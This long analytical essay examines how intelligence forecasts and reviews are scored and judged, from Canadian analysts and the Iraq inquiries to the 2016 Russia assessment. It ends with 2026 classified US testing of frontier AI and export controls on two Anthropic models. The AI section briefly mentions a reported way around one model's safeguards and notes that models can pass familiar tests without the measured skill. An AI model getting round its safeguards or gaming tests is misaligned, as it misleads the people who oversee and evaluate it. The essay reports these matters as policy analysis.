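Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen overall. In the example, two of the five events happened, a rate of 0.4, so uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Discrimination measures how far each group's rate is from that overall rate. Two of the three "80 percent" events happened and neither of the "20 percent" events did, so discrimination is [3 × (0.667 − 0.4)² + 2 × (0 − 0.4)²] / 5 = 0.107. Calibration error measures how far each group's rate is from its forecast, which gives [3 × (0.8 − 0.667)² + 2 × (0.2 − 0)²] / 5 = 0.027. The total is 0.24 − 0.107 + 0.027 = 0.16, as before.

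### Fifteen Canadian analysts

The best evidence on real intelligence forecasts comes from *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), which studied reports that 15 analysts on the Middle East and Africa wrote for the Canadian government between March 2005 and December 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts gave each forecast a probability, choosing from nine values ranging from 0/10 to 10/10. The reports that ministers and officials read did not include these numbers.

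The reports contained 3,881 judgements, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. The analysts had assigned numerical probabilities to 1,943 of these. The rest used words such as "could" and "might", which the analysts found too vague to translate into numbers. Two experts from outside the division then looked up what had happened. Each coded a separate set of forecasts, except for 50 that both coded, and they agreed on 90 percent of those. About a fifth of the outcomes were ambiguous. Mandel and Barnes dropped these and a few others, which left 1,514 forecasts.

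The Brier score was 0.074, which is 0.240 for uncertainty, minus 0.182 for discrimination, plus 0.016 for calibration error. About 94 percent of the forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent. The forecasts accounted for 76 percent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20 percent for the best political experts in an earlier academic study by Philip Tetlock.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on questions that were hard or important to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes attribute this to professional caution, since analysts have to defend their forecasts to sceptical managers. They corrected much of it by raising 75 percent forecasts to 90 percent and 90 percent forecasts to certainty, and lowering 25 percent forecasts to 10 percent. This cut the typical gap between forecast and actual frequency from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. But they tested the correction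 on the same forecasts they had used to choose it, so it would probably work less well on new ones. They advised other agencies not to copy it without studying their own records. An agency that had overstated its certainty about Iraq's weapons would have needed the opposite correction.

A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts and could code 2,013 of them. It again found very good calibration and discrimination, with underconfidence. A public data catalogue, *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2026), lists the probability, outcome and Brier score of each forecast in the original study, so outsiders can check the study's arithmetic. They would also need the wording of the forecasts to check the coding, but the catalogue's description does not mention it.

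Other analysts may instead be overconfident. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) scored 144 forecasts from ten documents. Two of the documents were the public key judgements of National Intelligence Estimates, and the rest came from private publishers. Events forecast in stronger language happened more often, but the forecasts were slightly overconfident. For example, readers took 15 of the events to be 60 percent likely, and seven of them happened. The sample is too small to draw many conclusions about US estimates in particular.

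### Forecasts about technology

The Canadian forecasts were mostly about politics and looked no more than about a year ahead. Governments usually want to know about a new weapon much further ahead. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) recounts how the Tauri Group, a consulting firm working for the Pentagon, checked technology forecasts in 2012. The firm extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 public documents by governments, companies and academics, and was able to verify 1,055. Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than random guessing. Forecasts based on numerical trends beat those based on opinion, and short-term forecasts beat longer ones.

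*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts from government documents needed more interpretation than others but succeeded about as often. Forecasters were as likely to expect a technology too late as too early. By contrast, the Pentagon's projections of Soviet threats had nearly always erred by overstating the threat, so that pattern was not simply typical of technology forecasting.

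Success rates in such studies vary widely. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that Fye's team rated 38 to 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead as successful, but only 14 percent of longer-range ones. Kott and Perconti also asked ten senior Army scientists to rate 81 predictions from the 1990s about ground warfare in 2020. The average mark was 0.76 out of 1, with 0.87 for information technologies such as sensors and 0.65 for physical ones such as guns and vehicles. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) found a similar pattern in a famous 1967 list of 100 predicted innovations. Fewer than half arrived on time, but about 80 percent of those in computers and communications did.

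Much of the difference between 14 percent and 0.76 probably comes from the scoring rules. Fye's team allowed an event to miss the predicted year by at most 30 percent of the forecast's length, so a forecast made in 2000 about 2020 was correct only if the event occurred between 2014 and 2026. A technology that appeared in 2005 would fail this test but pass Kott and Perconti's, which accepted anything available by 2020. Kott and Perconti also gave partial credit and treated statements that something was possible as predictions that it would happen, so their figure does not measure calibration.

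Neither rule fits an intelligence estimate very well. Kott and Perconti counted a technology if any advanced country had it, whereas intelligence analysts have to predict which country will have it. They also did not count technologies that nobody had predicted, and they considered this omission a serious limitation.

### Obstacles and remedies

When the Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed the 1961 plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs, they told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success". According to *Value of Precision* (2017), the general who wrote the review meant about 30 percent, but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable. To score such vague phrases, Lehner's team asked several people to read a document and write down the probability they thought the wording conveyed. If the readers roughly agreed, the team scored the average. If they disagreed widely, it concluded that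 the wording conveyed very little. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest a quicker method, using the middle of the range for each standard term, so "likely" would count as 67.5 percent on the current official scale.

Neither method helps if the forecast event is vague. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, cites a 1975 forecast that a satellite system would relay data "at gigabit rates" by 2000, which could refer to a single link or the whole system. Dropping such cases may make forecasters look more accurate than they were, so Mandel and Barnes rescored their data with ambiguous outcomes counted as partly true. The Brier score rose only to 0.090. When they instead included the forecasts without numbers, treating each as 50 percent, it rose to 0.097. Both are still good scores, though counting an outcome as partly true also reduces the penalty for a confident mistake.

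Conditional forecasts made up 15 percent of the Canadian judgements, and Mandel and Barnes left them all out. A scorer could include a conditional forecast only if they knew its condition had been met. The Rumsfeld Commission's five-year forecast for North Korea could not be scored this way, because outsiders could not tell when the decision it depended on was made.

Policy can also make a sound forecast look false. If analysts correctly give each of 50 attacks an 80 percent chance, about 40 should occur. If officials act on the warnings and stop half of those, only about 20 will, and the analysts will look badly overconfident. This problem arose in the validity studies with a 1955 estimate that Brazil would move to the left. Brazil stayed moderate, partly because the United States gave it economic aid. A forecast can also lead to policy that makes it come true. A CIA official suggested in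 1984 that fear of a missile gap had led to an American build-up, which then spurred the Soviet Union to build more missiles.

Lehner and colleagues proposed having independent judges sort forecasts into three groups, those that had clearly affected events, those that might have and those that had not, and then comparing the groups' accuracy. They did not run this test, but saw no sign of the problem in their own data. This is only weakly reassuring, because eight of their ten documents came from private publishers, and governments were less likely to act on those forecasts.

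Easy questions make scores look better than they should, as Smith had complained. Friedman and Zeckhauser compare predicting a coin toss with predicting whether the top card of a shuffled deck is an ace. The best possible forecaster scores 0.25 on the coin and 1/13 × 12/13, or about 0.071, on the card (their article gives 0.077, apparently a slip). The lower score is much better, but the forecaster is no more skilled. They suggest comparing only analysts who work on similar subjects, or having someone rate in advance how predictable each event is. The Canadian researchers found that discrimination was lower on harder forecasts than on easier ones, but still good. In the follow-up, the key judgements, which are unlikely to be trivial, did as well as the rest.

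The shortage of important technology forecasts is harder to overcome. Two analysts might each call ten events 80 percent likely, when one is well calibrated and the other is so overconfident that only 60 percent of such events happen. The well-calibrated analyst has about a 12 percent chance of getting six or fewer right, and the overconfident one has about a 17 percent chance of getting eight or more right, so a reviewer could easily mistake one for the other. If each made 100 such forecasts, a reviewer who took more than 70 correct as the sign of good calibration would misjudge either analyst only 1 or 2 percent of the time. But an agency may make just one or two judgements in a decade as important as the 1995 missile forecast.

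Researchers have enlarged their samples by pooling forecasts from many authors and subjects, but a good average score on satellites and sensors is weak evidence that an agency can assess centrifuges well. New Space Economy recommends breaking a long-range forecast into dated milestones, so that a claim about 2040 would include signs to expect by 2028, 2032 and 2036. A reviewer could then start scoring it within a few years. But the milestones would not be independent tests, because analysts who have misjudged a rival's budget or engine may get all three wrong as a result.

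## What the reviews had in common and where they differed

Between 1976 and 2024, at least twelve reviews examined secret judgements about Soviet forces, scientific leaks, encryption, missile threats, Iraqi weapons and Havana syndrome. In the table below, the delay runs from the month of the estimate to the month of the review, with two exceptions. For GAO's audit of the nuclear triad, it starts with the 1981 study that argued for new bombers, and for the Butler review, it starts with the British dossier of September 2002.

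| Review | Who ordered it | Access to secrets | Delay in months | Question asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team B, 1976 | The president's advisory board and the CIA's director | The same data as the agencies | None (worked alongside that year's estimate) | Had the agencies underrated Soviet forces and aims? |
| Senate committee on Team B, 1978 | The committee itself | Primary documents and past estimates | 14 | Was the exercise fair and useful? |
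| Corson panel on open science, 1982 | The National Academy and the Pentagon | Secret briefings, with more for six members | No single estimate | How much did open science leak? |
| GAO on the nuclear triad, 1992 | A House committee | Wide, though the Pentagon withheld some data | 131 | Did evidence support the claims about threats and weapons? |
| Encryption committee, 1996 | Congress | Briefings for 13 of 16 members | No single estimate | What should encryption policy be? |
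| GAO on the missile estimate, 1996 | A House committee's chairman | The estimates but not the files | 9 | Did the estimate support its judgements? |
| Gates panel, 1996 | Congress | Analysts and background material | 13 | Were the assumptions and conclusions sound? |
| Rumsfeld Commission, 1998 | Congress | Data from across the government | 32 | How soon could a hostile state have an ICBM? |
| Senate committee on Iraq, 2004 | The committee itself | The underlying intelligence | 21 | Did the intelligence support the estimate? |
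| Butler review, 2004 | The British prime minister | Secret assessments and the public dossier | 22 | How good was the intelligence, and did the public get a fair account? |
| Robb-Silberman commission, 2005 | President Bush | Thousands of documents, but no power to compel testimony | 29 | Why had the agencies been wrong? |
| House subcommittee on Havana syndrome, 2024 | Its chairman | Partial, because the agencies withheld material | 21 | Was the 2023 judgement sound? |

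The median of the nine measurable delays is 21 months. Congress authorised the Iraq war in the same month as the estimate, and the invasion began five months later. Even a review as quick as GAO's 1996 review would have come too late, and GAO was quick partly because it could not see the files.

The three Iraq inquiries share a row in the next table because their findings and effects overlapped.

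| Review | Main finding | Effect on policy | How it has held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team B | The agencies had misread Soviet aims | Influenced later official estimates | Soviet missiles were less accurate than feared |
| Senate committee on Team B | The panel on Soviet aims was one-sided | None on weapons, though later analysts adopted some of its ideas | Its praise for the accuracy panel looks too generous |
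| Corson panel | Universities were a very small source of leaks | A presidential directive three years later | Soviet files largely agreed, though less so on conferences |
| GAO on the triad | The Pentagon had mostly overstated the threat | Cuts matched its advice, but the Cold War had ended | The Pentagon accepted five of the six findings presented in public |
| Encryption committee | People could debate the policy without secrets | The government partly followed it within months | Its 56-bit benchmark was out of date in two years |
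| GAO on the missile estimate | The estimate overstated certainty and hid assumptions | None clear | The text released in 2024 supports it |
| Gates panel | Hasty, naive work but no political pressure | None clear | Its forecast for 2010 was right |
| Rumsfeld Commission | A hostile state could build an ICBM in about five years | Strengthened the case for missile defence | None appeared in five years, but its doubts about warning held up better |
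| Three Iraq inquiries | Analysts or officials made weak evidence look strong | Too late for the war, but they led to new analytic rules | The errors are well established, their causes less so |
| House subcommittee on Havana syndrome | The judgement "lacked analytic integrity" | The intelligence director's office withdrew it in 2026 | Unresolved |

### Patterns and their exceptions

Reviewers repeatedly found hidden assumptions and overstated certainty. The 1995 missile estimate almost took for granted that no country would sell an ICBM, and the Iraq estimate stated flatly that Baghdad had biological weapons, based mainly on one man's claims. But researchers who scored Canadian intelligence analysts' forecasts found that the analysts were underconfident. These researchers scored every forecast they could, whereas most reviewers examined estimates that people already disputed, and bold claims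 are more likely to cause disputes than hedged ones. Overconfidence may therefore be more common in the estimates that attract reviews than in intelligence work generally.

Reviews have also changed analysts' rules more readily than policies that governments had already adopted. The Iraq inquiries produced new standards for sourcing and uncertainty, but by then American troops had been in Iraq for more than a year. The main exceptions are the Corson panel and the Rumsfeld Commission, which both worked while policy was unsettled. In 1982 officials were still deciding how far to extend controls on research, and in 1998 the United States had not committed itself to a national missile defence. Both groups also had powerful allies who wanted the same result before the review started. A review seems most likely to change policy while the decision is still open, so the usual delay of nearly two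 years can reduce its influence.

A reviewer can also overcorrect. Team B and the Rumsfeld Commission both thought the agencies were too relaxed, and both were too alarmist themselves. The Gates panel was equally critical of the 1995 estimate but came much closer to the truth. It had tested the agencies' forecast against the engineering record, whereas Team B and the commission had put forward a rival view of the threat, which needed as much checking as the original. Rival views still have a place, since the agencies' own forecasts of Soviet forces in the 1960s had been too low and needed to be challenged.

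### Which estimates get a review

Few people ask for an inquiry into an estimate that proved right, which distorts the lessons reviewers draw, and hindsight bias adds to the distortion. Suppose 20 of 100 estimates turn out wrong, and analysts left an important assumption unstated in 60 percent of both the wrong and the right ones. A reviewer who reads only the 20 failures will find the fault in 12 of them and may well blame it for the errors, without seeing that 48 of the correct estimates had the same fault.

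Political controversy probably explains the choice of cases better than error does. The 1995 missile estimate was reviewed three times within three years, although its main judgement was correct, because it was an obstacle to a weapons programme that Republicans wanted. The reviewers could not have known that the judgement was correct, since its forecast ran to 2010. The reviewed estimates therefore include some that were right, but nearly all were useful to one party and irritating to the other.

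Controversy can also prevent a review. The CIA's analytical directorate routinely reviews its own work on high-profile subjects and uses the results to train analysts. It did not review the assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election, because officers considered the subject too politically sensitive. Outsiders argued about that assessment for the next nine years.

### Three reviews of one assessment

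That assessment is a good test of independence because reviewers with different sponsors all examined the same paper. President Obama asked for it on 6 December 2016. The agencies dated the most secret version 30 December and published a short one on 6 January 2017. They judged that Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to undermine faith in American democracy and damage Hillary Clinton, and that he "aspired" to help Donald Trump win. The CIA and FBI had high confidence in the judgement about helping Trump, while the National Security Agency had moderate confidence. Most of the later argument has been about this point.

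The Senate reviewed the assessment under Republican leadership while Trump was president. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* found it "coherent and well-constructed", with no significant faults of tradecraft. The senators thought the split over confidence was justified and properly presented, and everyone they interviewed who had worked on the draft denied political pressure. But they noted that haste was one reason the draft lacked a formal comparison of competing explanations. The committee issued summary findings in July 2018 and the full volume in April 2020, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Senate Intel Releases New Report on Intel Community Assessment of Russian Interference* (2020). Counting from December 2016, the summary took 19 months and the full volume took 40.

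Republican staff on the House Intelligence Committee did a separate review. In 2018 the committee said publicly that most of the analysis held up but that the judgements about Putin's aims did not meet proper standards, as The Washington Times (2018) reported. The staff's longer secret report, last revised in September 2020, draws much the same distinction. emptywheel's *Think of the HPSCI Report as a Time Machine* (2025), a hostile commentary, lists eight findings from the report. The first is that most of the judgements were sound, and the other seven mostly attack the claim that Putin wanted Trump to win. The staff found serious flaws in three of the 15 sources behind that claim and nothing remarkable in the other 12. Kash Patel, whom Trump later made director of the FBI, was one of the lead staff members, according to two sources cited in CBS News' *Gabbard releases more Russia documents,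 prompting concerns over intelligence sources*.

The CIA carried out its own review in May and June 2025, eight and a half years after the assessment, on the orders of its director, John Ratcliffe. Its reviewers praised much of the work, which cited 173 intelligence reports and was clearer than most assessments about gaps and confidence. But they thought the judgement that Putin wanted to help Trump deserved only moderate confidence. The assessment defined high confidence as generally requiring good information from several sources, yet it emphasised a single secret report for this judgement. It also left out credible reporting that Putin was more ambivalent. The CIA's two senior managers for Russia had asked its then director, John Brennan, to drop the judgement, arguing that it was weakly supported and that the paper did not need it.

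The senators and the CIA's reviewers disagree less about confidence than they first appear to, because they asked different questions. The senators asked whether the agencies had argued freely and recorded their differences, and they had. The CIA's reviewers asked which agency had applied the definition correctly, and sided with the National Security Agency. That agency had raised the same objection in December 2016, nine years earlier, so the criticism does not depend on hindsight. It also suited Ratcliffe, but the written dissent is better evidence for it than anyone's opinion of his motives.

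The Senate and CIA reviews conflict over the Steele dossier, a set of unverified claims about Trump that his opponents had paid a former British intelligence officer to collect. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the agencies had not used the dossier in the body of the assessment, only in an annex that the FBI had insisted on. The CIA found that the main text referred to the annex as the fourth item supporting the judgement about Trump. A disclaimer said that the agencies had not relied on the dossier for their conclusions. The senators may not have counted a reference to the annex as using the dossier, but a reader who saw it listed as supporting evidence could easily have done so.

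Newsday pointed out that the CIA's memo did not address the later investigations that had reached the same conclusion about Russia's motives. That is a fair limit for a process review, as long as nobody uses the review to claim that the conclusion was false.

### What officials made of them

Ratcliffe's claims went well beyond his own analysts' findings. *CIA reviews report on Russian interference in the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, by NPR's McLaughlin, quotes a post on X in which he alleged that former officials had manipulated intelligence and silenced dissent to "get Trump". His analysts had criticised Brennan severely, but the officers who drafted the paper had consistently told them that they did not feel pushed towards particular conclusions.

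Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, went further when she released the House staff report that July. ODNI's *New Evidence Uncovers Obama-Directed Creation of False Intelligence Report* (2025) said the documents confirmed a "treasonous conspiracy" led by Obama. Her list of the report's key findings leaves out the first, that most of the judgements were sound.

Democrats also overstated the evidence, though far less. The House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Response to DNI Gabbard’s Claims on Russian Election Interference in 2016* (2025) correctly pointed out that earlier investigations, at least four by its count, had reaffirmed the central conclusion. It also cited the CIA's review as confirmation that the dossier had played no role, but the CIA's reviewers had complained that the reference to the dossier made unsupported claims look like credible evidence.

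Comparing each reviewer's findings with what the sponsor wanted shows that the reviews disagreed less than the press statements suggest. The Republican-led Senate committee upheld a paper that a Republican president called a hoax. Ratcliffe's analysts called the paper defensible, and the House Republicans accepted most of it. Findings that disappoint a sponsor are the easiest to believe. Criticisms that pleased the sponsor need other support. That support exists for the criticism of the confidence level, but it is much thinner for the charge of deliberate fabrication.

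The House staff spent about 1,400 hours on the assessment and its sources, mostly in a vault at CIA headquarters, and held 20 interviews, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Background on Development of the 2017 HPSCI Majority Staff Report* (2025). They could check every citation, but they could not search for reports the drafters had seen and not cited, and saw such reports only if the agencies supplied them for some other reason. They also complained that a ban on computers delayed them by four months and that the FBI kept them from about 30 key people. The CIA then held the finished report, according to a cover note to the House Intelligence Committee's *Majority Staff Report on the Intelligence Community Assessment* (2025). Gabbard released it 58 months after the last revision, when probably few of its readers were still open to persuasion.

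In May 2026 FBI agents questioned about a dozen current and former CIA officers who had worked on the assessment, according to The Straits Times' *FBI questions CIA officers over Russia assessment in Brennan probe, sources say*. They were investigating whether Brennan had lied to Congress in 2023, which is a proper question for a prosecutor. But the CIA's review relied heavily on blunt emails in which officers objected to their director's decisions. If officers now expect the FBI to question them over such emails, they may stop writing them, and future reviewers will have much less evidence.

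### The inspectors general and the prisoners-of-war estimate

Complaints about an estimate can also go to the agencies' own watchdogs. In May 1998 the agencies issued an estimate of how far Vietnam was cooperating over American prisoners of war and missing servicemen. Senator Robert Smith published a long critique that November and asked the agencies to retract the estimate. The request went to two boards of senior intelligence officials that had considered the draft for approval in April, so Smith was in effect asking them to overrule themselves. They voted unanimously to let the estimate stand.

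He kept pressing, and in March 1999 the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the inspectors general of the CIA and the Defense Department to investigate. Greenewald (2019) reproduces their account of these events in *A Review of the 1998 National Intelligence Estimate on POW/MIA Issues*. The inspectors general began a joint inquiry in April and dated their 178-page review 29 February 2000, 21 months after the estimate.

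The inspectors had two advantages over most other reviewers. They worked inside the departments whose files they needed, and neither the drafters nor the senator had picked them. The committee also asked them to examine Smith's charges as well as the estimate. Nobody has published a comparable check of the House subcommittee's charges about Havana syndrome, so outsiders have had to choose between the subcommittee's word and the agencies'. But an inspector general still works within the organisation under review, and two of them working together cannot supply expertise that neither office has.

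### Checking a review's effects 22 years later

Later reviewers can assess what a review achieved. The House Intelligence Committee did this in August 2026 for the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which had reported in July 2004. Crawford, who had led the Havana inquiry, and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat who had called the House staff's Russia report "shoddy and partisan", both put their names to the committee's assessment.

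The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* examines the intelligence-related recommendations among the commission's 41. For each, the committee set out to establish whether Congress had adopted, changed or declined it, and then how well it had worked. These two questions are easy to confuse. For example, the commission wanted a national centre that would both analyse terrorist threats and plan operations against them. President Bush created one about a month after the commission reported, and Congress soon wrote it into law. But the centre never took on the full operational role the commission intended, so although a simple count would record the recommendation as adopted, the centre's record can't show whether the original design would have worked.

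Effectiveness is even harder to judge. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission, later recalled that most of its members felt better communication among the agencies would have prevented the attacks. That belief can't be tested directly, and large attacks are too rare for a before-and-after count to prove much. Changes to the rules for writing estimates are easier to test, because analysts make thousands of forecasts. A reviewer could compare the accuracy of similar forecasts made before and after a change, if the forecasts had been kept.

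The committee was also awkwardly placed to judge one of the commission's five main proposals, stronger congressional oversight of intelligence, because that oversight is the committee's own job.

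## The classified US assessments of frontier AI in 2026

Most of the estimates reviewers have examined concerned weapons that American analysts had no access to. Some of the classified US assessments of AI that began to affect policy in 2026 should be easier to check, because American companies built the models and government testers can run them. Others still depend on judgements about what China or another rival can do. The public has seen very little of either kind.

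### The classified benchmark

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cyber defence agency, CISA) 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process", a secret way of testing how capable AI models are at advanced cyber operations. The three departments also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not otherwise define.

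The order leaves "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult CISA, the White House's cyber and science advisers and others. Read literally, this means the director decides where the threshold lies. Merve Hickok, who runs a think tank on AI policy, reads it as also giving the director the final word on whether a particular model crosses it (Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*). The order says only that "the Federal Government" will make that second decision, so she may well be right that the same official makes both.

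Companies take part voluntarily. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered, and can give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Under the order, the 30 days end when the first outside partners get the model, which is earlier than the public release often cited in press reports.

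The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a compulsory licence or clearance for releasing such a model. This is weaker than a ban on licensing, because officials can still use their powers under other laws, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says the scheme will have gaps if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It suggests that Congress consider whether to require testing by law. It adds that the order provides no new money and leaves unclear what resources the agencies will have for technical work such as the benchmark. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), CISA had no access in April to Anthropic's Mythos, the model causing the most alarm about hacking,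 although other government agencies were using it.

### Reasons for secrecy and what the White House disclosed

Hickok, though a critic of the order, gives the main security argument for classifying the benchmark. An adversary who saw the tests could work out which methods of attack the government can and can't detect. A second reason applies to any test of AI. Models learn from published material, so a model may do well on a familiar test without having the skill the test is supposed to measure.

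Both arguments are good reasons to hide the test questions, but weaker reasons to hide how many models the government has tested, who took part in a decision or how often the NSA's director overruled the other agencies. Scale AI, which works with the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, showed that partial disclosure is possible. It withheld the data for DualChem, a test of 600 questions about chemistry that has both harmless and dangerous uses, but described the test's purpose and method and reported that about 30 frontier models typically answered about half the questions correctly (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). A few kinds of detail that could be published about chemistry might have to stay secret for cyberattacks, but an overall score reveals much less than the questions do.

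Hickok's main complaint is about oversight. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives GAO no role, and she expects outsiders will be unable to get the criteria or the results through freedom of information requests. She contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where officials publish criteria and keep records that courts or independent experts can eventually examine. She also cites news that the administration had asked the Commerce centre to stop publishing its model assessments, which would have removed the obvious public comparison for the NSA's secret ones.

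The order doesn't mention GAO, but that doesn't take away the auditors' legal right to federal records. It does put the most important records in the NSA, an intelligence agency that could refuse them access, as the CIA did over the missile estimate in 1996. Hickok somewhat overstates the secrecy in another respect, since the order directs the agencies to share assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", though that wording leaves open how much detail they would share.

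On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework. The benchmarks and thresholds were classified, as expected from the order. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, the framework itself was unclassified, but the White House did not publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft. The White House also declined to say what the tests measured or when companies would start to use the framework (Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

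It is hard to justify keeping an unclassified document secret with the argument about attackers. By early September, the advocacy group Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies over the framework (Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). Even if the group gets the framework, it would learn the rules for companies but not where the threshold lies or which models have passed it.

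### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

While the departments were still writing the framework, the government restricted two models by other means. In April, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had given Mythos to a limited group of companies and institutions because it was too good at finding weaknesses in software for a general release. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It was the same kind of model, but had safeguards that passed questions on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to a less capable model. Mythos 5, which lacked some of these safeguards, was available only to vetted organisations.

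On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)), but the department did not publish it.

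It was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to hardware. The encryption controls of the 1990s also covered software, but buyers received a copy of it. Customers of Fable 5 instead send requests to a computer that may never leave the United States, and get answers back. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, doubts that existing law clearly covers this kind of remote access. The government appears to have relied on the idea of a "deemed export", under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as exporting it, even if both people are in the United States.

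### Competing accounts of the reason

The best-documented account is that officials had learned of a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, which an Amazon researcher had reported and Amazon's chief executive had passed on. Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It also studied a report that it believed was behind the order, and concluded that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed the research and found "no unique capabilities" that justified such a reaction. But David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, found it "difficult to fathom" how anyone could call the problem less than serious. TechSpot, which quotes both men, notes that Amazon is both a big investor in Anthropic and a competitor.

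The second account, suggested by some reporting, is that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Hoefer (2026) cautions in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that this came from a single source, and that Anthropic said nobody in the government had raised it with the company.

There were also political reasons to be suspicious of the order. Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have let the government use its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and in response the administration had told federal agencies to stop using them. The Pentagon had then declared the company a supply-chain risk. A week after the order, Trump said he no longer considered Anthropic a threat to national security, "but a week ago, maybe". These events are a good reason for someone outside the administration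 to read the evidence officials had on 12 June, though they don't show that officials invented a danger.

TechSpot reported that Anthropic had launched Fable 5 without briefing the US government first, but Anthropic said it had spent weeks before the launch testing the safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers. The records of those tests would show what officials already knew on 9 June, and whether they learned anything important in the next three days.

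### Two standards for control

Hoefer describes two ways to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to restrict. Under a capability standard, the government acts if the model can do something sensitive. Under an incremental standard, it acts only if the model would let an adversary do materially more than the adversary already can.

Suppose a model finds 90 of 100 hidden flaws in a test, and a model that anyone can download finds 85. The capability standard is based on the 90, and the incremental standard mainly on the extra five. Anthropic's defence used the incremental standard, as did an argument in a letter from more than 100 cybersecurity experts, who told the government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

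Hoefer thinks there is a serious argument for the capability standard, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, and a government that waits for proof that a model is unique may act too late. The capability standard is also easier to apply, since testers need to examine only one model. Under the incremental standard, they need to know what every other model can do, including any that China has built but not released. Even with a sound test of Fable 5, an official could therefore still need an intelligence estimate to decide what to do about it.

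It isn't clear which standard the Commerce Department used. Any later reviewers would need to know, because evidence that would refute the order under one standard would be irrelevant under the other. If officials applied the capability standard, Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 was an argument for restricting GPT-5.5 too. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

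### From the order to the withdrawal

On 26 June, the government eased the controls. In another letter, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners, listed in an annex, to use Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained restricted, although it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. The difference makes sense if officials worried mainly about who could use the technology, since only the partners were vetted. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government.

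The same day, OpenAI said it would at first offer its new model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. It did so at the administration's request and planned to release the model more widely in the coming weeks. Anthropic had received a legal order, with a letter that a court or an auditor could in principle obtain, but a request may leave much less of a record. The departments still had five weeks to set the threshold for a covered model, so if officials had a standard for GPT-5.6, it wasn't public.

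On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)). Lutnick cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach unauthorised users (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). In return, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity and to help write standards for later models.

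These promises concern future conduct and don't show what had changed in the evaluation. Anthropic might have fixed the weakness. Officials might have decided they had overrated it, or accepted the same risk for other reasons. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that several outlets attributed the reversal to criticism from industry and fear of losing ground to foreign rivals, but called this analysis, not an official explanation. The obvious documents for a reviewer to compare are whatever assessment the department relied on for the order of 12 June and its evaluation of 30 June, because they concern the same two models less than three weeks apart.

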